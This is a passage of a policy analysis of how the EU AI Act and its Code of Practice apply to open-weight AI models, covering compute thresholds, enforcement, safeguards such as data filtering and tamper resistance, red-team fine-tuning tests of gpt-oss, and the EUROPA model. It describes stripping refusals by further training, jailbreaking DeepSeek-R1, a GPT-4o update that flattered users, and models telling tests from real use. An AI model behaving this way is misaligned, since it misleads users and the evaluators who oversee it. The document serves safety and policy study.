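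The Code suggests, among other measures, delaying publication of the weights. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. The developer loses a few months, but outsiders have time to find flaws while it can still correct them. However, some misuse becomes practical only when people can modify a model, so a trial without serious problems would not prove that publication is safe.

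After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model, but it can no longer see what users ask. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting feedback and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. It can provide access on its own premises or through an API, and does not have to publish that version.

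The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, but the developer of an open model may never find out. De Gregorio points out that attackers can remove watermarks and keep their activity from being recorded, which makes it hard to trace an attack to a particular model.

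The Code's security commitment requires developers to protect model weights from theft only until they publish or delete them. It also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means one strong open release, from any country, lowers the security that the Code requires for every weaker closed model.

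A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and explain to the AI Office how it does so, and it can expect more requests for information. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI, the French company that publishes many of its models. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

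Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all major developers of open-weight models, were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation, and TechInformed noted at the start that no Chinese company had signed. The Code therefore covers the leading closed models much better than the open ones.

### Three models under the thresholds

The following examples use the Commission's counting rules. The models are hypothetical.

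**A model just under the threshold.** A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow, the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On this estimate, the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it must keep tracking the total compute.

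It then has the model write 6 trillion tokens of practice answers, keeps the best tenth and trains the model further on those. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total becomes:

- original training: 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- writing the answers: 2 × 10¹¹ × (6 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training on the best tenth: 6 × 10¹¹ × (6 × 10¹¹) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP
- total: about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP

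The model has crossed the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. But the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data. If the developer published the generated answers, the total would apparently be only 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same weights would then qualify for the open-source exemption, although publishing the answers would not make the model safer.

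Suppose a developer distills a small model from a frontier model that has 1 trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, twelve times the threshold. The student has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them generated by the parent, which takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute used to train the parent doesn't count toward the student's total, but the compute used to generate private data with it does, which adds 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

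If the developer publishes the student under a suitable licence, it needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The student might still have inherited enough of its parent's skill at finding software flaws to help attackers. The counting rule would cover it only if the parent had generated about 4.8 trillion tokens, nearly half of the training data. If another company's closed model had generated the data, the developer might not know the parent's size, so it could only guess at the figure.

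Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes an open model that has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the original took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The insurer fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens from its own files, which takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Here that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2,500 times what the insurer used. The insurer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

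If the insurer could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit would be a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still almost 700 times the compute the insurer used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional cases. Even then, the basic documentation duties would cover only the changes they made. The insurer may have other duties for the finished product, for example if it is a system that sets insurance premiums.

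This is sensible for insurers and most other businesses, which would stop adapting open models if every adjustment made them answerable for systemic risk. But the rule is based on how much compute a change uses, not on how it affects the model. De Gregorio notes that people can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than it took to train. Someone who published a model modified this way would normally fall well below the limit. The Commission could still treat them as a provider, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or risk. But the original developer still bears the burden of anticipating most dangerous modifications before release.

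### Copies, compute and foreign developers

If a developer fails to meet its duties, the European Commission can demand information, test the model, require changes and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a last resort, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the developer of an open-weight model could take down only its own copy.

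The CEPS think-tank commentary *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but the company's model weights remained freely available, including on the US-based repository Hugging Face. Anyone can copy such weights to mirror sites and file-sharing networks in other countries.

A withdrawal would still have some effect. Large cloud companies would probably stop offering the model, and businesses worried about compliance would look for another. The model would spread more slowly, and people would take longer to build tools around it. But these effects fall mainly on legitimate users and would hardly affect a criminal group with a copy on its own machines.

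The reliance on compute is easier to fix, because the Act does not depend on it entirely. The Commission could designate the distilled model in the example above once it had evidence of the model's abilities, and the scientific panel could alert the Commission to the model. But that evidence will usually come after release, from people who have tested the published weights, because a developer of a small model has no duty to notify the Commission. Designation would then oblige the developer to assess and mitigate risks that it can no longer control. It would be more useful for the next version, or for a model that the developer still offers only through its own servers.

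De Gregorio proposes that regulators focus on specific dangerous capabilities, such as reliably writing working attacks on critical software, and adjust the rules according to whether tests show that a model has them. This would exempt harmless models that use a lot of compute and cover dangerous ones that use little. It would also require tests that predict real harm. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly in one test of offensive cyber knowledge, but the test was multiple choice, and De Gregorio acknowledges the limits of that format. A compute threshold is more practical in one way, because a developer can apply it before the model exists.

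The Act is harder to enforce against foreign developers. It applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that this has little effect when the company has no assets, staff or revenue in Europe. An open model does not earn its developer money from each user, so the developer loses little money if Europeans stop using it. He compares the situation with that of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from European data-protection authorities.

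The comparison fits some developers better than others. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has other businesses in Europe that it would not want to put at risk. A small laboratory that only publishes weights has much less to lose. Developers of most open models do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, because the exemption removes that duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Even where the duty applies, a representative cannot control copies that other people share.

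Supporters of the Act can reply that its main protection comes before release. A developer that complies has to notify the Commission, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable while it still has the only copy. This is a good answer for Mistral or Google, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, and the Commission has the least power over the developers least likely to cooperate.

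CEPS therefore also suggests that the AI Office should be able to test models for offensive cyber capabilities itself, without relying on developers' reports, and that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub should have duties of their own, because most people get their models there. Under the present guidelines, a platform that only hosts somebody else's model is not its provider. A duty to remove models that the Commission has ordered off the market, for instance, would cost platforms fairly little and would work whether or not the developer cooperated. It would not stop determined users from getting the file elsewhere, for the reasons CEPS gives. Requiring platforms to check every upload for dangerous capabilities would cost far more and could drive small developers away.

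### Europe's dependence on Chinese open models

According to CEPS, the open models that Europeans use come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories. The Chinese models are attractive because they are close to the frontier, free to download and usually released under permissive licences. CEPS reports that the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This shows that open models are good enough for much everyday work, but it is weaker evidence that they match closed models in specialised areas such as cyber operations.

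American companies do not always offer an alternative. Cerqueira Da Costa notes that Meta chose not to release some of its models officially in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. It would then have to produce a copyright policy and training-data summary for a model it did not train. If the model posed systemic risk, it would also have to meet all the Article 55 duties. The same would happen if a Chinese developer added an EU exclusion to its licence, so European companies have good reason to read the terms of each new version.

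Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% come with basic information on their training data. He concludes from the last figure that most do not meet the Act's definition of open source, but this seems mistaken because the definition does not require developers to release training data. The figure does suggest that many developers have not yet published the training-data summary that the Act separately requires, though those that released their models before August 2025 still have time to do so.

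The lack of documentation is a practical problem for European users. The Act normally requires a developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's limits and meet their own legal duties, but the open-source exemption removes this obligation. A company that uses an open model for recruitment or medical advice has to rely on whatever the developer publishes and on its own tests. CEPS also cites findings by the security company Palo Alto Networks that users could easily get around DeepSeek-R1's safeguards.

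Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, but the developer could stop publishing new versions, or the Chinese government could restrict their release abroad. European users could keep fine-tuning the version they had, but it would gradually fall behind newer models. A company that only needs to summarise documents could manage with an old model for years, while a cybersecurity company would be worse off within months because its opponents might have newer ones.

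The EU Open Source Strategy, which the Commission published alongside CADA in June 2026, is non-binding, so it cannot add safety duties for open models or waive those in the AI Act. Such changes would have to come through the Act itself, the Commission's power to adjust the thresholds, or a revised Code.

This dependence also makes the Act harder to enforce. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of a widely used Chinese model, European companies that had built products on it would need a replacement of similar quality. Some could switch to Mistral, and others would probably move to a closed American service, which a foreign government or company can cut off. The Commission may therefore hesitate to use withdrawal, its strongest power, against open models unless the danger is severe.

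## How far open-weight models can be made safe

Nobody can recall a published model, so most of the protection has to come from what the developer does before release. Researchers have tried several ways of building safety into the weights. Their best results so far concern biology and come from small models. No comparable defence exists against misuse for cyberattacks, and the strongest open models are only a few months behind closed ones.

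### What changes once the weights are public

Once a model's weights are published, it loses the filtering and monitoring that protect a closed model, and the developer can no longer replace a faulty version everywhere. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, for which no such reversal was possible.

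A corrected version of an open-weight model protects only the people who install it. Users can switch off any filters that come with the model, leaving only its training to refuse, which further training can undo at little cost. A company that fine-tunes the model on harmless data may even weaken its refusals without noticing.

Attackers do not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. One capable team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A developer therefore has to judge an open model by what a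 skilled attacker could turn it into.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Further training can remove a model's refusals, but if the model never learned a subject, an attacker would have to teach it from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can be protected by not teaching it biology that could help someone build a weapon.

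The researchers filtered the training data in two steps. A simple program searched each document for listed terms, passing about 92% of documents and flagging the rest. A small language model then classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and dropped every flagged document.

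They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. They tested the models with harmless questions that indicate whether a model knows the dangerous field. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test, but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

The researchers also simulated an attack by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). They held up more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after the main training.

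These are the strongest published results for any safeguard on open weights, but the models were tiny by current standards. By the usual formula, training each one took 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹), or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a quarter of the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about 1/440 of the threshold for systemic risk. A larger model may infer more from the text that remains. The attack was also small, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and a government or a rich criminal group could use many more.

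Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the attacker had also trained the model further. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper may need little help from a model. That is a fair point about a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, but it is less convincing for a model that can read hundreds of papers and plan an experiment.

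OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because most facts appear in many documents, and a model trained on half of those documents will still be exposed to most of the facts.

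Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for most fields. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines, the AI company that publishes the Inkling models, explains that much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Offensive cyber skills overlap with ordinary programming and with defence, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them. Removing everything useful to a hacker would probably make a model a poor programming assistant, which few companies would want to publish.

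### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can instead leave the knowledge in and try to make it hard to recover. Some simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the attacks stop working. Others use "unlearning" to try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.

Developers of tamper-resistance methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Other researchers overcome these defences much faster, and according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps in their tests. Methods that last longer tend to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

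Better defences may not help much, because attacks are cheap. Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence ten times as strong would raise the cost to hundreds of dollars, which might deter a casual attacker but not a criminal business. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, though nobody has shown how big.

A newer idea is to concentrate dangerous capabilities in separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the published version. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted customers. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

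Few developers report using any of these techniques. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training against tampering, and only gpt-oss came with a test of the effects of tampering. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders cannot check.

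### Testing for the worst case

The gpt-oss test is the most detailed public example of how a developer can estimate the danger before release. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" danger level in its own safety policy.

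In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, practice on 264 hacking exercises hardly improved the model's performance. It stayed below o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier, and it published the weights.

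A real attacker might still do better, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that using more training data or better software tools, or restoring the filtered documents, could draw out more capability. They also did not give the competing open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling in 2026 and had four outside organisations examine the model before release. Versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models do. Both companies deserve credit for checking, but each chose its own tests and its own standard for passing. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

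### Releasing in stages

The Code of Practice suggests delaying publication of a model's weights, but this can miss misuse that only appears when people modify the model. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which customers fine-tune the model while the developer keeps the weights. This would reveal some of that misuse while the developer can still close the accounts involved.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

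Staged release allows time to find flaws and prepare defences before a model's weights are published, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to modify once they are out. Most of the benefit is lost if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### How many months open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the best current figure for the gap between open-weight and frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

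AISI gave open and closed models the same cyber tests, looked for pairs with similar results, and counted the months between their release dates. One set of tests has 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. In the other set, the model has to carry out an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. The best-known of these tests has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

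| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The headline range describes the best open model, GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model lagged further on the long attack, so open models may be better at single tasks than at sustained operations. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

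The figure covers only cyber skills. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months, using other organisations' data from before the July study. The two ranges are close enough to summarise as "about half a year".

The gap could widen again. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights at the end of July, less than four months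 after the April jumps, so the model's shortfall is compatible with a lag of four to seven months.

The lag gives policymakers some warning. When a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, they can expect a model with a similar skill to be available for download about half a year later, without the monitoring applied to closed models, and defenders have until then to prepare. EU legislation takes much longer. The Commission hopes the Cloud and AI Development Act will be adopted about 18 months after proposing it, and in that time open models could catch up with three successive generations of leading closed models. A rule that names particular models or skills would therefore be out of date before it applied.

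### How much risk an open model adds

Developers defend most open releases by arguing that they carry little marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing models, search engines and textbooks. This is a sensible starting point, because withholding a model protects nobody and deprives honest users if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers.

The risk added by an open-weight model should be measured against what attackers can already get, including what they can coax out of closed models despite the safeguards. Comparing it with the best closed models can understate that risk. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and it first gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations. If a developer published an equally capable open model six months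 later, it would be behind the closed frontier but would still be a large gain for criminals, because they could not freely use Mythos Preview.

Small additions can also accumulate. A rule might allow any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Six releases in a row that each add 4 points would all pass, and together they would raise the available level by 24 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method has this problem and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. In practice, that means a fixed ceiling that applies even if a competitor's model is already close to it.

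The evidence of actual harm is uneven. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is serious harm on a large scale. Nobody has documented a catastrophe that depended on an open language model, but this may be partly because most open models have not yet been capable enough. The record so far is therefore limited evidence about the risks of a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

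### The case for openness

Open weights have made much of the research in this section possible. Outsiders discovered how shallow refusal training is because they could study the internals of open models, and developers of closed models can use the same findings. AISI's researchers rely on access to weights for some of their safety work. The developer of a closed model can give outsiders access, but it chooses who they are and can end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find.

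Competition is the most tangible benefit of open-weight models for ordinary users. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. At the lower price, a hospital or a small software company can afford to use AI far more, and so can a criminal. Open models also let people adapt AI to smaller languages and specialised professions that a large American company might ignore.

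Defenders need strong models too. A security team handling a break-in may not want to send details of its network to an outside company, and a closed model may refuse to analyse malicious code. An open model avoids both problems. The team that won a US government competition in AI-assisted cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

In EU policy, the most important argument for open-weight models is still that they protect against being cut off better than any arrangement with a closed provider could, however friendly the provider.

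Most of these benefits, including much of the safety research, do not require the most capable model in existence. Cyber defence is the main exception, so the strongest reasons for publishing a very capable model arise in the field where publication is also most dangerous. It is unknown whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and Thinking Machines, which makes its money from open models, says the same.

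### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making a model's openness depend on demonstrated safety. All three work at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that also proposed Special Compute Zones. The paper describes four possible outcomes but does not number them or tie them to test scores. The Concordia–Z.AI framework, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, sets more specific conditions.

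| Outcome in *Beyond the Binary* | When it applies | Closest zone in the Concordia–Z.AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | A credible standard rates the risk as low | Green: the risk is acceptable even after somebody removes the safeguards |
| Only verified researchers can download them | The model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value | Yellow: restricted or staged release, with added safeguards |
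| Researchers use the model in a closed environment, without the weights | They can do useful work without a copy | Yellow |
| No release | Nobody can show that release is safe | Red: the model crosses a "red line", such as one for biological or cyber threats |

The middle tiers have a precedent in medicine, where databases such as UK Biobank give sensitive records only to approved researchers. The comparison is imperfect because a single leaked copy can make a model permanently public. The closed environment avoids that risk, but it leaves users dependent on access that can be cut off, and open models attract European governments because they avoid that dependence.

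Özcan and colleagues want government institutes such as AISI to develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields like chemical weapons, but they do not give any single body the final decision. Developers would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the model meets the standard. They also suggest that the AI Office's network of evaluators could work on methods for open models. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk before release, so a tiered standard could define what result is good enough.

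Verification would require access to the weights, because testing the finished product reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into. It would also require specialists who can train the model as an attacker would, and the chips to do so. Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Without a capable outside body, developers would still be assessing their own models under the tiers.

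Özcan and colleagues illustrate the present disorder with an example from 2025. Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common test existed to settle whether it was.

Foreign developers are the harder problem. If five companies can build a model with some dangerous skill and four withhold theirs, but the fifth ignores the tiers and releases its own, attackers will download that one. The marginal-risk argument would then exempt the other four from the tiers, since their models would add no further risk. If a European company alone kept to the rules, it would lose users to its competitors, and Europe would depend more on Chinese models without being noticeably safer.

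Some Chinese developers seem willing to take part. Z.AI helped write a framework that calls for suspending a release when a model crosses a red line, and it released GLM-5.3 in stages. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has also asked open-source developers and communities to agree on shared rules. However, the framework is voluntary, and GLM-5.3 still became free to download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, far behind closed models on safety.

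Even partial cooperation would help. If the two or three developers closest to the frontier waited for tests, defenders would gain months when the new skill is rarest. Once the less careful developers caught up, the tiers could do little more. An agreement that covers China would therefore help much more than a stricter European standard.

### Public money for better safeguards

Private companies have limited reasons to pay for this research. Safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released cost money, may make the model slightly worse and mostly benefit people outside the company. Casper and colleagues add that the work is also risky for researchers, since attackers will eventually get past almost any technique.

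CFG's *AI Preparedness* makes twenty recommendations to European governments and lists research on hardening models against misuse among the six most urgent. The reasoning is partly political: better safeguards would let Europe keep the benefits of open models and reduce the pressure to restrict them. It is unclear how much EU money already goes to safeguards for open models in particular.

Some of the most useful experiments would need little new hardware. At 40% utilisation, JUPITER, the strongest AI factory, could match the computation of one *Deep Ignorance* training run in about 40 minutes. A run 100 times larger would take a little under three days and reach almost a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. Two such runs, one with filtered data and one without, would show whether filtering, the most promising safeguard, still works on models closer to those that worry governments. A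 university could already apply to EuroHPC for the computing time, but it would still have to pay the researchers and find specialists who know which biology texts to remove.

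## Using public compute to train a European open-weight model

EuroHPC has already promised computing time for an open model far larger than those in the data-filtering experiments. In June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium to train a model on public supercomputers and publish its weights. CADA would give later projects like this a stronger claim to public compute.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

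The Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with a single winner, on 13 February 2026 and closed it two months later. An announcement by an Italian supercomputing centre, Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), gives the main terms:

- A private company must lead the project. Industrial members must be established in the EU and under EU control, and universities may join them.
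- Applicants must have developed models with at least 100 billion parameters and have expertise in all the official EU languages.
- The model must have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design, such as a "mixture of experts", in which only a few parts of the model process each token.
- It must comply with the AI Act and with open-science principles, including open weights and architecture.
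- The winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year, plus support from the AI factories.

The model should also outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

These announcements do not name a licence, although the AI Act's open-source exemption depends on one. In an earlier competition for models of at least 30 billion parameters, the organisers accepted either release under an open licence for non-commercial use or publication of research findings alone, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A non-commercial licence would not qualify for the exemption.

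The European Commission named the EUROPA consortium as the winner on 19 June 2026 and promised a model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, a company founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius, leads the consortium. Marchandon reported in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn set it up with the German research organisation Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said on 25 June 2026 that the consortium would train the model from scratch and release it within a year.

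Domyn has experience at roughly this scale. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models with 10, 263 and 355 billion parameters. Domyn's investors include Rabobank, BNY and the Abu Dhabi company G42. A minority stake held by G42 would be compatible with EU control, but Domyn declined to give Reuters details of its funding.

Sharka promised that the model would be fully open-source and reproducible, which is more than the published terms require. He also plans to collect data from governments and other institutions. This may conflict with his promise, because nobody can reproduce a model without its training data, and a government may not let Domyn publish the data it shares.

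### How far the computing time goes

The organisers stated the award as a percentage, so its value depends on the size of EuroHPC's machines. Suppose those machines together match 60,000 H100 chips, or two and a half times JUPITER alone. The winner would then have 1,500 H100-equivalents for a year, about 13 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that allows:

1,500 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

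This is much more than in the earlier competition, whose four winners shared 8 million hours and €1 million, according to CORDIS. One winner, Multiverse Computing, is now a prospective customer of the planned Czech gigafactory, so small public awards can help create later customers for compute.

But 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is modest by the standards of large developers. A full large gigafactory could do 16 times as much in 90 days. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, says that no private European company has matched EUROPA's share of computing capacity. It also reports that Mistral has borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, Mistral would have about nine times the computing capacity assumed above for EUROPA.

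### Whether the model would cross the AI Act's threshold

For a mixture of experts, the usual formula counts only the "active" parameters, those that process a given token. If all 400 billion parameters were active and the consortium trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and would take almost two years with the computing time assumed above. The consortium therefore has a strong practical reason to choose a mixture of experts. The table shows how much the design matters at 15 trillion tokens and at 36 trillion, the figure for one model in the Commission's guidelines.

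| Active parameters | Training on 15 trillion tokens | Training on 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 400 billion (the whole model) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the model had 40 billion active parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, training would take about ten weeks and use roughly a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold. With the same number of tokens, the model would cross the threshold only if it had more than about 111 billion active parameters. Neither the Commission nor Domyn gave the number of active parameters or training tokens when they announced the award, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold.

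The compute figure alone may not determine whether the Commission designates the model, because capabilities also count and the Grand Challenge's goal is a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems. If EUROPA fully achieved that goal with only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission would still have good grounds to designate it.

### What the consortium would have to do before publication

Suppose the consortium expects to cross the threshold and follows the Code of Practice. Domyn, as its leader, would presumably be the model's legal provider. Its main duties would come in roughly this order:

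1. Adopt a copyright policy before gathering the training data.
2. Estimate the total training compute and notify the Commission that the model will cross the threshold.
3. Protect the weights from theft during training, on supercomputers that many other people use.
4. Define an acceptable level for each systemic risk and test the model against it, including versions that testers have fine-tuned to remove the safeguards.
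5. Give independent evaluators access, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed as safe.
6. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable once anyone can modify the model. If it is not, reduce the risk or withhold the weights.
7. Complete the technical documentation, publish the training-data summary and send the AI Office a report with the safety evidence.
8. Publish the weights, then keep monitoring for misuse and report serious incidents.

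If the model stayed below the threshold, the Commission did not designate it, and the licence qualified for the exemption, the developer would only have to provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and would not need outside testing of the model.

Above the threshold, Domyn would do most of the testing itself. The European Commission acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, so Domyn might have to look abroad for independent evaluators. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027, which may be too late for a model due by June that year. The AI Office can also demand access and evaluate the model itself.

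The Commission has a potential conflict of interest. It chose EUROPA, helps provide its computing time and has promised the public a model at the forefront of AI, but it would also have to restrict that model if the tests went badly. An independent evaluation with published results would make a favourable decision easier to trust.

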